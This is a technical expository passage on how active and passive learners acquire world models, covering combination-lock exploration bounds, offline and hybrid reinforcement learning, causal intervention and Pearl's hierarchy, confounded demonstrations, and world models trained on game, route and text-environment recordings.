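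To separate poor questions from poor reasoning, Menaged and colleagues gave the data from each failed run to three passive algorithms, which try to build an automaton by merging states that look alike. If at least one algorithm found the right automaton, the model had collected enough information but failed to infer the automaton from it. Otherwise, the researchers attributed the failure to the model's choice of queries. Every model failed in both ways, but poor queries accounted for most failures by the weaker models and a smaller share of those by the stronger ones. The division is approximate, because merging algorithms can miss an automaton that the data determine. The algorithms' successes don't contradict Gold's theorem, because it concerns the worst cases as automata grow, and the automata in this study had at most nine states.

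The success rates are from the first half of 2026 and may be well out of date, because newer models have since replaced the ones tested. The agents also could not run code. If they had been able to write and run L*, which is a short program, they would have had a method that solved all 80 automata.

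## Steering to states that random behaviour rarely reaches

An active learner fails on the password machine because nothing changes until the whole word is right. Suppose instead that the learner can see its progress through a combination lock with 20 steps and four buttons at each step. The right button leads to the next step or, at the last step, gives a reward. A wrong button leads to a dead end, where nothing more happens until the lock resets. As a Markov decision process, the lock has 21 states (the 20 steps and the dead end), four actions and a horizon of 20.

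A learner that presses buttons at random gets the reward about once in 1.1 trillion (4²⁰) episodes. It gets past the fifteenth step about once in a billion episodes, and each further step takes four times as many.

An active learner can remember the right buttons it has found, press them again to return to the furthest step it has reached, and try a new button there. With four buttons at each of 20 steps, it needs at most 80 tries. After a right press it continues in the same episode, so only a wrong press forces it to start a new one. At most 60 of the tries can be wrong, so the learner opens the lock within 61 episodes, and in about 31 on average.

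In 61 episodes, the learner can also find out what every button does at every step. Even someone who knows the combination would need at least 61 episodes to demonstrate this, because each wrong press ends the episode.

### When the logging policy comes first

Xiao and colleagues proved that this gap is unavoidable if somebody has to fix the logging policy before seeing any data. In an environment with S states, A actions and horizon H, even the best such policy may need on the order of

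A^min(S−1, H) · ln(1/δ) / ε²

episodes before a learner can find a policy within ε of the best, with failure probability δ. For the lock, min(S−1, H) is 20.

The proof uses a lock designed around the logging policy. The combination is the action the policy takes least often in each state, which has a probability of at most 1/A. The reward at the end is noisy, with an average of either +2ε or −2ε, and the learner has to decide whether opening the lock is worthwhile. Only episodes that reach the end are informative, because nothing else in the environment depends on whether the average is positive or negative. At most one episode in A^H gets that far. With ε = 0.05, δ = 0.05 and noise of variance 1, the learner needs about 80 episodes that reach the end, which for the 20-step lock means roughly 9 × 10¹³ episodes in total.

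Letting the adversary choose the combination after seeing the policy only rules out lucky guesses, because any policy written in advance opens a lock with a random combination with an average probability of 4⁻²⁰. Pressing all buttons equally often gives the best guarantee. A policy that presses one button 40% of the time and the others 20% each can face a lock that it opens only once in 5²⁰ episodes, about 1/87 as often as with equal pressing.

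Learning a world model has the same problem. If the last button works only some of the time, like the sticky lever, a learner whose data never include the last step can't predict how often it works.

Xiao and colleagues showed that the bound still holds, up to constants, even when the logging policy is already within 2ε of the best. If the reward at the end of the lock is worth at most 2ε, a policy that fails at the first step is already within 2ε of the best. To halve that possible shortfall to ε, the learner must still find out what happens at the end.

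Passive learning remains feasible when the horizon is short or the states are few. With four actions and a horizon of five, random behaviour produces any given sequence of actions once in 1,024 episodes on average. When outcomes are certain, the shortest route to any reachable state has at most S − 1 steps, because it never visits a state twice. An environment with few states therefore can't contain a long lock. The bound also describes the worst environment of a given size, and many environments are much easier. In the three-room building, a visitor who starts in the hall with both doors shut and acts at random has about a one in 366 chance of entering the vault in the first four steps. A wrong action only delays the visitor, so one who keeps going will get in before long.

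### Exploring without a goal

A learner that returns to the frontier relies on outcomes being deterministic. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) gives a method that also works when outcomes are random. The agent first explores without any reward. It then receives a reward function, which an adversary may have chosen, and must find a near-optimal policy without collecting more data.

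The method defines a reward for each state and time step, for example one point for being at step 7 of the lock after six presses. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then learns policies that earn this point, and so reach that state, as reliably as possible. The agent keeps all these policies and collects data by repeatedly picking one at random and following it, taking a random action when it reaches the policy's target. It then counts how often each action led to each next state. These frequencies estimate the transition function, and a planning program can use them with any reward.

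Jin and colleagues proved that, ignoring constants and logarithms, this takes at most

H⁵S²A / ε² + H⁷S⁴A / ε

episodes, and the same data serve any number of reward functions. No power here depends on H or S, so the requirement grows polynomially, whereas for passive data it can grow exponentially. The bound is very loose for small problems. With ε = 0.05, it comes to about 2 × 10¹⁶ episodes for the 20-step lock, more than the passive learner needs and absurdly more than 61. For a 40-step lock, it is about 4 × 10¹⁹, while the passive requirement has risen to 10²⁶.

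The resulting model is less accurate for states that are hard to reach whatever the agent does, because the agent can't collect enough data about them. Jin and colleagues call a state δ-significant if some policy reaches it at a given step with a probability of at least δ, and they guarantee coverage only of these states. For the 20-step lock with ε = 0.05, their δ is about three in a million. Errors in rarer states hardly change the expected reward of any policy, so a planner can ignore them. But someone who wants to know what would follow a rare accident may get a wrong answer from the model.

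When the reward is known, the number of episodes needs to grow only like S, the number of states. Jin and colleagues proved that it must grow like S² if the learner has to prepare for every possible reward. That learner has to estimate the probabilities of up to S next states after each action, whereas a learner with one known reward needs only a single number, the expected future reward.

More structure in the environment can remove the need for these extra episodes. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022) studies linear Markov decision processes, where the transition probabilities depend linearly on a few known features of the state and action. The learner then needs no more episodes, to leading order, than it would with a known reward. It accepts a larger error on combinations of features that are hard to produce, because no policy is likely to encounter those combinations.

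### Data that already cover the environment

The exponential gap disappears if the learner can sample state–action pairs directly, as some simulators allow. Someone could list the lock's 84 pairs in advance, as with the building's 48, and a passive learner could work out the combination from the results. If outcomes are random, the number of samples needed per pair grows only polynomially with the horizon and 1/ε.

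Even active learners benefit from being able to jump to any state. *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?* (2023) studies very large environments in which the learner only has to match the best policy in a given family. It constructs a policy family for which a learner needs polynomially many samples if it has a simulator that lets it jump to any state, but more than any polynomial if it has to reach states by acting through each episode.

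A passive learner can also succeed without a simulator if the logging policy happened to go to the right places. A common measure of this, the concentrability coefficient C*, compares how often the best policy and the logging policy visit each state and action at each time step:

C* = max over h, s, a of d\*(s, a) / d(s, a)

Here d\* is the probability that the best policy is in state s and takes action a at step h, and d is the same probability for the logging policy. *Policy Finetuning* (Xie, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) proved that, ignoring logarithms, about H³SC\*/ε² recorded episodes are enough to find a near-best policy, and that no method can find one from substantially fewer.

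With random presses, C\* for the lock is 4²⁰. If the logs come from an operator who knows the combination but presses a wrong button 5% of the time, C\* is only 2.8, because 36% of the episodes reach the end. If the operator never makes a mistake, C\* is 1, the best possible value for finding a policy, but a world model trained on those logs has no data on the 60 wrong buttons. The careless operator's logs are better for training a world model. A given wrong button at the last step appears in about one in 160 episodes, so 1,000 episodes will very probably include every wrong button at least once. The 61 episodes collected by an active learner would also be enough, even if a different learner trained on them.

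Good results from recorded data often depend on coverage of this kind. Xiao and colleagues examined the benchmarks for passive reinforcement learning and found that the promising results almost always came from data produced by a noisy version of a near-best policy. They consider this unrealistic, since people often want to learn from data precisely because they have no such policy.

### When good coverage is not enough

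Large environments have too many states for a table, so many methods approximate values instead. The value of an action is the expected total reward after taking it and then following a given policy. In the two results below, each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by a factor γ less than 1, so with γ = 0.99 the learner looks about 100 steps ahead.

*Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Zanette, 2020) assumes that the best policy's values are a linear function of d + 1 known features. A helper who knows every environment that might occur, but not which one will, chooses the best possible fixed data set. The learner sees the exact transition probabilities and rewards at every point in it. Zanette proves that this data set must still be exponentially large in d, while an agent that chooses as it goes needs only d + 1 trials.

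In the hard example, an action is a point in part of a d-dimensional ball. One safe action always gives a reward of ½. Every other action gives no reward, except that one tiny region near the edge of the ball may contain a prize. A fixed data set has to include points in every region where the prize might be, and the number of these regions grows exponentially with d. With γ = 0.99 and d = 21, this takes more than 10¹¹ recorded steps. But the transition probabilities depend on the direction of the prize region, so an adaptive learner can work out that direction from 21 trials and use one more to check whether there is a prize.

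Zanette's helper can choose data with excellent coverage of the features, but this doesn't help the passive learner. In a small table, the helper could include every state–action pair, so this gap between active and passive learners wouldn't arise.

Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found a different obstacle, which remains even when the logged data has strong coverage. They assumed that no policy visits any state–action pair more than 16 times as often as it appears in the logs. The learner is also given two candidate value functions and knows that, for every policy it considers, one of them is exactly right. In ordinary supervised learning, choosing between two candidates takes a handful of examples. Here any method needs at least on the order of S^(1/3) samples, where S is the number of states. An environment with 60 on–off components has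 about 10¹⁸ states, so it would require at least on the order of a million samples.

The trouble comes from states that the data include but no policy can reach, which Foster and colleagues call over-coverage. An agent acting in the environment never encounters these states, but in a collection of separate transitions they create misleading correlations with reachable states, and when there are many states the learner can't correct for them. A second theorem shows that even when real policies produced the data, the number of samples must grow either polynomially with the number of states, or exponentially with the coverage ratio or the effective horizon. Stronger assumptions about the value functions remove the problem, but adding a single function to the family of candidates can make those assumptions false.

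Both results concern finding good policies, and prediction can be easier. In Zanette's example, the 21 trials that reveal the prize's direction could be part of a fixed data set. These trials determine the whole transition function, so a passive learner can predict every next state and is uncertain only about the reward. More generally, if a learner has a small family of candidate transition functions that includes the true one, it can choose among them by supervised learning. If no policy visits anything more than C times as often as the data do, the learner's average prediction error under any policy is at most C times its error on the data. Such a learner could also plan with its model. This doesn't contradict Foster and colleagues' theorem, because their environments must have far too many possible transition functions for this method to work with few samples.

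### Combining recorded and fresh data

An agent that has recordings can also collect new data, which researchers call hybrid learning. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Augmenting Online RL with Offline Data is All You Need*, studied a simple way to do this. Their agent adds its new episodes to the recorded ones and always tries the policy that could plausibly be the best given all the data. After N₀ recorded and N₁ new episodes, the expected reward of the final policy falls short of the best by about

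1 / √(N₀/C + N₁)

up to factors that depend on the environment. C again measures how poorly the recordings cover the best policy, though with a different definition from that of C\*. If C is 10, then 1,000 recorded episodes are worth 100 new ones. Huang and colleagues proved that no method can improve on this dependence on N₀, N₁ and C by more than constant and logarithmic factors.

To end up with a good policy, an agent needs recordings that cover the best policy. If it also has to perform well while it learns, it benefits from recordings of inferior policies, because they save it from losing reward by trying those policies itself.

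An earlier result by Xie and colleagues looks more pessimistic but is compatible with Huang and colleagues' result. In Xie and colleagues' setting, a learner can either follow a given reference policy or explore on its own, and each episode counts equally against its budget. They proved that the learner needs on the order of H³S·min(C\*, A)/ε² episodes. Following only the reference policy achieves this when C\* is below the number of actions, and exploring from scratch achieves it otherwise, so mixing the two gains nothing substantial in the worst case. Huang and colleagues' formula also implies that a learner with a fixed budget should use all of it on the more productive kind of episode. Recordings help because they already exist and use none of that budget.

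Mixing does help when the reference policy is good only up to a certain step, as Xie and colleagues also showed. Suppose the logs contain the first 15 steps of the lock's combination. An active learner can replay these and search only the last five, which takes at most 16 episodes instead of 61. Neither the logs alone nor random presses from the start would open the lock in a reasonable time.

Recordings often come from an older version of the environment or from an imperfect simulator. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Algorithmic Framework for Hybrid Reinforcement Learning in Tabular MDPs*, gave methods that use an upper limit ν on how much the transition probabilities have changed. The shift can add a term on the order of H²ν to the shortfall in total reward, and more recordings do not reduce it. With H = 20 and ν = 0.01, H²ν is 4, out of a maximum total reward of 20. The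 agent therefore also computes an estimate from the new data alone and uses whichever estimate gives the tighter limit. Wu and colleagues argue that without some prior knowledge of the shift, no method can guarantee an improvement over ignoring the recordings. Zhang and Sinclair (2026), in *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs*, obtained similar protection for a family of larger environments. Their method gains from recordings that have good coverage or come from a similar environment, and otherwise does as well as learning only from new data.

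Passing on a trained value function instead of the data can lose most of the benefit. Li and Zhang (2026) proved in *Provably Efficient Offline-to-Online Value Adaptation with General Function Approximation* that even if every value an agent receives is nearly right, it may need as many new episodes as an agent starting from nothing. This happens when it needs a final accuracy finer than the errors in those values. The agent does gain if each value is either exactly right or wrong by at least some minimum amount, because it can then find the faulty regions and relearn only those. This pattern may arise when the recordings cover some starting positions well and others not at all.

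Developers of language models already combine the two kinds of data. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) gives the example of InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI also kept training the model on some of its original training text so that its performance on public benchmarks would drop less.

### Systems that random inputs explore well

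At the opposite extreme from the lock are linear dynamical systems, which engineers use to describe things like heating, motors and aircraft near steady flight. The state x is a list of numbers, the input u is another, and the next state is

x′ = Fx + Gu + noise

where F and G are unknown matrices. Suppose x contains the temperatures of ten rooms and u the settings of ten heaters. Each heater's effect is proportional to its setting, and the effects add up. No setting leads to a dead end, and random settings soon produce measurable changes in every room that a heater can affect.

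Active learning can still reduce the amount of data needed, but usually by a modest factor. In *High Effort, Low Gain*, Chatzikiriakos, Jamieson and Iannelli (2025) studied how much it helps a learner identify the true system from a finite list of candidates. They limited the average power of the inputs, since otherwise the learner could make the noise negligible by using huge inputs. Random inputs spread this power evenly over all directions, while the best input concentrates it where the candidates' predictions differ most.

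In one of the paper's examples, the candidates differ only in how the system responds to one input, and d other inputs affect unrelated parts. Random inputs put only 1/(d + 1) of their power into the relevant input, so the best design provides d + 1 times as much information through the inputs. With ten heaters, only one of which has an uncertain effect, the best design provides ten times as much. With 20 inputs the factor is 20, far smaller than the active learner's advantage on the 20-step lock, which was in the tens of billions. If the candidates differ equally in all directions, random inputs are already optimal.

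Two simulations with a three-dimensional system showed both situations. In one, three alternatives differed from the true system in a few particular entries of F, and designed inputs identified the true system much faster than random inputs. In the other, there were 20 alternatives with random differences, and the advantage was much smaller. Wagenmaker and Jamieson's 2020 design criterion, which doesn't use the list of candidates, did about as well as random inputs in this second case, even with knowledge of the true system.

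A real learner doesn't have access to the true system, so it can't compute the best input directly. Chatzikiriakos and colleagues' algorithm picks a likely candidate, designs inputs as if that candidate were correct, and updates its estimate after each batch of measurements. In the simulations, it did about as well as a version that was given the true system. Finding the best input for each batch can be computationally hard, especially with many candidates. When the uncertainty is spread over the whole system, random inputs may be the better choice because they take less computation, even though they need somewhat more data. Simchowitz and others proved in 2018 that a limited amount of data from random inputs is enough to identify a linear system.

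## Intervening to find causes

Random inputs are enough to identify a linear system because somebody sets them from outside. A record of what a system does by itself can leave questions open however long it is. Suppose a log notes every hour whether a pump is running and whether a valve is open, with these frequencies:

| | Valve shut | Valve open |
|---|---|---|
| Pump off | 40% | 10% |
| Pump on | 10% | 40% |

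In one model that fits the table, the pump controls the valve. The pump runs in a random half of the hours, and the valve follows it 80% of the time, opening when the pump is on and shutting when it is off. In a second model, the valve controls the pump in the same way. Both models give 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% for "on and open" and for "off and shut", and 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% for each of the other two cells. The models are observationally equivalent, meaning that they assign the same probability to every possible log, so another million hours of data would only measure the four percentages more precisely.

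Suppose an experimenter switches the pump on by hand at random times and looks at the valve. The valve will be open 80% of the time in the first model but 50% in the second, because there forcing the pump on has no effect on the valve. About 25 trials are enough to tell the models apart with 95% confidence. In the usual notation, due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, P(open | on) is the frequency in the log, which is 0.8 in both models, and P(open | do(on)) is the frequency when somebody forces the pump on, which is 0.8 in the first model and 0.5 in the second.

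Alternatively, a hidden thermostat could control both the pump and the valve. Forcing the pump on would then leave the valve open half the time, as in the second model, so the experimenter would also have to set the valve by hand and watch the pump.

The number of rival models grows very quickly with the number of variables. *The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) analyses a system equivalent to a panel with a main switch, ten relays and ten lamps. The relays follow the main switch, and each lamp lights only if the main switch and all the relays wired to it are on. Without intervention, everything is on or off together, so all 2¹⁰⁰ possible wirings produce the same log. If the wiring is random, a passive learner's chance of getting it right is at most one in 2¹⁰⁰, however much data it has. An experimenter can leave the main switch on, force one relay off and see which lamps go out. Ten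 such experiments, one per relay, reveal the whole wiring. Fewer are not enough in general, because there are 100 possible connections and each experiment gives at most one yes-or-no result per lamp.

### The causal hierarchy

Pearl sorts questions into three layers, roughly seeing, doing and imagining. The first concerns what tends to occur together, the second what would happen if somebody intervened, and the third what would have happened if somebody had acted differently. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) proves the causal hierarchy theorem, which states that data from one layer almost never settle all the questions in a higher one. "Almost never" means that the systems in which lower-layer data do settle everything make up a zero share of all possible systems, just as the single point 0.5 makes up a zero share of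 the line from 0 to 1.

*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) shows that observed frequencies never determine the results of all interventions. For example, even if the pump and the valve were unrelated in the log, the pump might still affect the valve while a hidden cause exactly cancelled that effect in the data.

Most of the earlier gaps between active and passive learners were in how much data or computation they needed. Random presses eventually open the 20-step lock, and with unlimited computing power a passive learner could find an automaton that fits its examples. Here, as Bareinboim and colleagues point out, no amount of data or computation is enough for a passive learner.

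The theorem assumes no prior knowledge of the mechanisms, and it doesn't rule out answering particular questions. If an engineer knows that the pump acts on the valve and that nothing else influences both, the 80% in the log also applies when someone switches the pump on. Emadi found that knowing which variables directly affect which others closes nearly all of the gap between seeing and doing, provided that every combination of values sometimes occurs and there are no hidden common causes. With hidden common causes, a gap can remain even when the learner knows all the direct links between the observed variables. The order of events also gives a world model some causal knowledge, because an action can't change what happened before it.

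Experiments don't settle questions in the third layer. Suppose a headache goes away in half the people who take a pill and half of those who don't. The pill may do nothing, or it may cure half the people and prevent the other half from recovering. Every trial would give the same percentages in both cases, because nobody can take the pill and also not take it. Active learners have no advantage here, but a world model that predicts the next state given each action needs only the second layer.

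### How many experiments it takes

*On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012) counts the experiments needed to find all the direct causal links among N variables. Each experiment randomises some of the variables and records all of them. The count assumes no hidden common causes, no feedback loops, an unbiased sample, and experiments that run long enough to show for certain which variables are related.

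Randomising a variable shows what it affects but cuts it off from its usual causes. An experiment that randomises one variable of a pair shows whether that variable directly affects the other. An experiment that randomises neither shows whether the two are linked, but often not in which direction, and one that randomises both shows nothing about the link between them. In the worst case, the experimenter needs two experiments to settle a pair. The first must randomise just one of the variables, and the second must randomise either just the other variable or neither.

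If each experiment randomises only one variable, N − 1 experiments are always enough for N variables and sometimes necessary, so eight variables can require seven. Eight variables take only four experiments when each can randomise any number of them at once. If the variables are numbered from 0 to 7 in binary (000 to 111), each of the first three experiments corresponds to one digit position and randomises the variables that have a 1 there.

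| Experiment | Variables randomised |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 5, 6, 7 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 6, 7 |
| 3 | 1, 3, 5, 7 |
| 4 | none |

Any two numbers differ in at least one binary digit, so for every pair of variables at least one experiment randomises exactly one of the two. But the first three experiments all randomise variable 7, so they can't show what affects it. If they show that 7 has no effect on 3, then 3 may affect 7 or the two may be unconnected. The fourth run, which is pure observation, shows which is true. With only seven variables, the experimenter can leave the number 7 unused and skip the fourth run.

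When each experiment can randomise any number of variables at once, log₂(N) + 1 experiments, rounded down, are enough to find the causal structure among N variables, and in the worst case that many are necessary. For 1,000 variables, that is 10 experiments, compared with 999 if each can randomise only one variable. If each can randomise at most two, eight variables take five experiments. Hidden common causes make the problem harder, and Eberhardt and colleagues conjecture that N single-variable experiments, or 2 log₂(N) experiments that each randomise many variables, are always enough in that case.

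The experimenter can write this list before running any experiments. If each experiment manipulates only one variable, adapting to earlier results can't reduce the number of experiments needed in the worst case, though it can save experiments when many of the possible links are missing. So finding causes requires control over the variables but little or no adaptivity in the worst case.

### Learning from other people's experiments

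A passive learner can therefore get the same information by reading the results of the four experiments. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested whether it can also learn to experiment by reading about experiments, in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*. They trained a neural network purely by imitation on records of an expert's actions. Every episode had a new causal system of five variables, A to E. The expert first set each variable in turn to 4 or −4 and saw how all five values changed. It was then told which variable to maximise and chose the best intervention.

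In the training records, D never affected E, even indirectly. Lampinen and colleagues then let the network act in new systems where D had the strongest effect on E. It ran experiments, found the link and earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices matched the optimal choices more often than they matched simpler rules, such as repeating the intervention that had produced the highest value or relying on correlations. In another version with ten variables, the network received a cue showing which five mattered and correctly limited its experiments to those, even for combinations it had never seen in training.

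The network needed to experiment in the test as well. Its reward was much lower if it could only watch the new system or had to act immediately. It also needed varied training. The original records covered 1,277 patterns of causal links. With 428 patterns the network generalised less well, and with 195 it did poorly. It never saw the same episode twice, so the study shows that passive learning of this kind is possible, but not that it is data-efficient.

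In a harder task, the network saw images of objects and had to find out whether unusual colour, shape or texture earned a reward. It could alter an object and then pick one up to test a guess. During training it also had to predict short explanations, such as that shape mattered and the chosen object was the only square one. It learned much less well without them. In a related test, the rewarded object in the training records was always unusual in all three ways, so the recorded actions and rewards alone couldn't show which one mattered. Networks trained to predict explanations about shape later chose the object with the unusual shape, and those trained on explanations about colour or texture chose the object that was unusual in that way.

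Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text, did a written version of the task after reading four examples. Only two of the three features ever mattered in the examples. Chinchilla could find the third when it mattered in the test, but only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning. It did worse when the expert in the examples stopped experimenting as soon as it had the answer, and much worse if the feature that never mattered in the examples was texture, which the expert tested last. Chinchilla dates from 2022, but the newer models that Menaged and colleagues tested on hidden automata also wasted some of their questions.

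Lampinen and colleagues expect agents with some active training to acquire more robust strategies, and they do not claim that passive learning is as good as active learning. Their causal systems were small, had no feedback loops and allowed few actions, and the network had the right inputs and outputs for the task. The expert also produced unusually good data. It tried every variable and chose the sign of each change at random, so its choices revealed nothing about the system beyond what the record showed.

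### When the actor knew more than the record shows

Most recorded actions are not experiments. People act on what they know, and the record may leave that out. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, use an example with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who has been told where the prize is always opens the right box. The log lists only which box the expert opened and what was inside, so it contains nothing but prizes. A model trained on it will predict a prize whichever box is opened. An agent that uses this model to choose for itself will be certain of a prize and get a frog half the time:

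P(prize | box 1) = 1, but P(prize | do(box 1)) = ½

The expert's hidden knowledge is a confounder, a common cause of the action and the outcome. More data do not help, because every episode has the same bias. The same can happen with the sticky lever. If a mechanic can hear when it is about to work and pulls it only then, the logged success rate will be 100%, but a visitor who can't hear the difference will succeed only 70% of the time.

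Noise in the expert's behaviour reduces the error but doesn't remove it. In another of Ortega and colleagues' examples, one of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which is best and plays it in 60% of rounds, and each of the others in 10%. In the log, every machine pays out in 0.6 × 75% + 0.4 × 25% = 55% of the rounds in which the expert chose it. Someone who picks a machine without knowing which is best will win only 0.2 × 75% + 0.8 × 25% = 35% of the time.

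An agent that imitates such a log can also go wrong by treating its own choice of a machine as evidence that the machine is good. In two of three simulated runs of twenty rounds, such an agent settled on a bad machine. When the agent treated its past choices as interventions and learned only from the payouts, it found the best machine in all three runs. The demonstration is small, but the reasoning behind it is exact.

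The bias disappears if the record includes everything the actor used to decide. For example, if the log of a Markov decision process records the full state and the logging policy depends only on that state, then P(s′ | s, a) in the log equals P(s′ | s, do(a)), and the only obstacle is coverage. The bias also disappears if the actor chooses at random, and it becomes small if the observations reveal most of what the actor knew. An active learner can avoid it by recording what its choices depended on. For demonstrations by an expert who is no longer available, Ortega and colleagues found no general solution without assumptions about what the expert knew.

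### Records from several environments

Differences between environments can sometimes replace an experiment. Suppose a second building has the same kind of pump and valve, but its pump runs 80% of the time instead of 50%. If the pump controls the valve, the valve will be open 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time, and it will still respond correctly to the pump 80% of the time. Someone who believes the valve controls the pump has to assume both that the valve is open more often for some other reason and that the pump responds to it differently, running 94% of the time when the valve is open and 50% when it is shut, instead of 80% and 20%.

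A passive learner that assumes only one mechanism differs between the buildings can therefore conclude that the pump controls the valve. If both mechanisms may differ, the data from the second building don't show which controls the other. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, make the same point about prediction. Data from one environment generally can't show whether a label causes the features or the features cause the label. Features from a second environment, even without labels, can in principle show this if the learner knows what has changed.

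Extra environments are less useful when the important variable is hidden. *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (2026) analyses health records from several sites, where nobody observes the patient's true physiology directly and the site can also affect the outcome. In general, such records aren't enough to work out how the outcome depends on physiology at each site, so they aren't enough to predict what changing a patient's physiology would do.

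### Capable agents must contain a world model

Richens and Everitt proved that an agent that makes good decisions under a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model. They consider agents that make a single decision that doesn't affect the environment, such as a diagnosis or a bet. The agent finds out how somebody has changed the environment and must then choose well without further training.

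The proof finds the point at which the agent changes its bet. Suppose an agent bets on whether the valve is open, without seeing the pump or the valve. An experimenter announces a plan to force the pump on with probability p and otherwise force the valve shut. The valve is then open with probability p × q, where q is P(open | do(on)). A good agent bets on "open" once this exceeds one half. If q is 0.8, it will switch at p = 0.625, and if q is 0.5, it will have no reason to switch at any p. The switching point therefore reveals q, which could not be determined from the log.

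For almost all decision problems of this kind, an agent that chooses optimally under every such interference contains enough information to reconstruct all the causal links and probabilities that affect its reward. If its choices are slightly worse than optimal, the reconstruction is approximate and may miss weak links.

Richens and colleagues proved a similar theorem in 2025 for agents that act over many steps in a Markov decision process. Every state must be reachable from every other, as in the three-room building. Suppose an agent can be given a choice of two goals, to pull the sticky lever n times with at most k successes, or n times with more than k. Its first action shows which goal it has chosen. A capable agent picks the likelier one, so the value of k at which it switches, divided by n, is close to 0.7. If the agent's chance of achieving any goal of up to n steps is at least 1 −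 δ times the best possible, its choices determine each transition probability P to within

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For the sticky lever, with δ = 0.1, this is about 0.07 for goals of 101 steps and 0.02 for goals of 1,001. The theorem fails completely for agents that optimize only for the next step, because they can be optimal without containing any information about the transition probabilities. Even an agent that is optimal for many-step goals need not represent whether the pump controls the valve or the reverse if both are part of the same state. Handling new goals in one environment requires less causal knowledge than handling changes to the environment.

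Two papers from 2026 relax the assumptions. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, allows agents that choose partly at random and requires them to do well only on average over the test goals. As the goals get longer, the bound on the average error then levels off at about the agent's average shortfall instead of shrinking to zero. Nayebi also proves that when an agent sees only part of the state, its memory must distinguish histories that call for clearly different predictions, as far as the tasks test them. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, also covers randomising agents and partly hidden states, and shows that competence on a much smaller set of goals is enough.

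These theorems start from a finished policy and show what someone could infer from it, so they imply nothing about how the agent acquired its model. The policy could come from the agent's own exploration, from recordings, or from a programmer who supplied the transition probabilities. In the experiments by Richens and colleagues, the agents were passive learners, trained on trajectories from a random policy. They failed completely at some goals, yet the researchers could still extract a fairly accurate model, and its accuracy improved as the agents mastered longer goals.

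The theorems do limit which data can produce such an agent because, as Richens and Everitt note, no agent can learn a causal model that its training data do not identify. An agent trained only on the hourly log of pump and valve, with no other knowledge, can't reliably place the right bets when somebody forces the pump on. It could learn to from 25 recorded trials, no matter who ran them.

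## World models trained on recorded data

Researchers have trained world models on recordings of board games, city routes, text adventures, Minecraft sessions and robot arms. These models did not control what data was collected. How well they predict the effects of unfamiliar actions depends heavily on who was acting in the recordings and for what purpose.

### Board games and taxi routes

Kenneth Li and others trained Othello-GPT in 2023 without showing it a board or the rules. It nearly always predicted legal next moves, and a simple classifier could read the position of the discs from its internal activity. One version learned from championship games and another from games in which a program picked legal moves at random.

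Both versions passed these tests, but a model can predict legal moves while tracking little of the board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which two players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 rows high. A column stays open until it is full, so a model that ignores the board and always predicts that every column is open is right in more than 99% of positions.

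Vafa and colleagues therefore looked at longer sequences and, as L\* does, treated the game as an automaton. If two openings lead to the same board, a good model should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different boards, it should identify which continuations are legal after only one of them. The Othello model trained on random games did well on both tests. The one trained on championship games allowed different continuations after most pairs of openings that lead to the same board. It also failed at once when the researchers replaced some of its moves with other legal moves, while the model trained on random games still played almost without error. Championship players avoid poor moves, so their games include few of the positions that follow poor moves.

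The same researchers ran a similar experiment on Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 street connections. They generated three sets of routes. The first contained the shortest routes between the pick-up and drop-off points of real taxi rides. The second contained the shortest routes after street lengths were randomly altered to imitate traffic. The third contained random walks. They trained a network on each set and had it give directions between new pairs of places. At every turn, there was some chance that a random legal turn replaced the one the network had chosen, and the network had to continue from there. The table gives the percentage of trips that still reached the destination by a legal route.

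| Training routes | Number of routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 2.9 million | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortest, with altered street lengths | 31 million | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | 91 million | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

The routes in the first set average about 40 turns, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about a third of them would have at least one. Nearly a third of the trips failed, which suggests that one detour was usually enough to cause a failure.

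The random walks were also the largest set, but size alone doesn't explain the result. The second set had ten times as many routes as the first, and the network trained on it was 17 times as large as the first set's network, yet it handled detours no better. Routes from drivers who always take the shortest path contain no examples of getting back from a wrong turn.

Even the random-walk model had no consistent map. For half of the places tested, it failed to treat two routes to the same place as equivalent. When the researchers reconstructed the map implied by its directions, they found streets that ran in impossible directions or would have needed flyovers. They also reconstructed a map from correct directions with random errors added at the model's error rate. That map was much more accurate, so the model's mistakes were not just random.

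### Text environments

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, trained language models to simulate an environment. Given the conversation so far and the agent's latest action, the model predicts the text the environment will return. These models fit the full definition of a world model more closely than Othello-GPT does, because the agent can supply any action.

The data covered five environments: household tasks (ALFWorld), science experiments (SciWorld), text adventures (TextWorld), an online shop (WebShop) and calls to software tools (StableToolBench). For the first four, the researchers recorded GPT-4o trying to complete tasks and kept both its successes and its failures. The training data therefore included many failures, since GPT-4o completed only about 35% of the science tasks and 29% of the shopping tasks. The tool calls came from a public data set.

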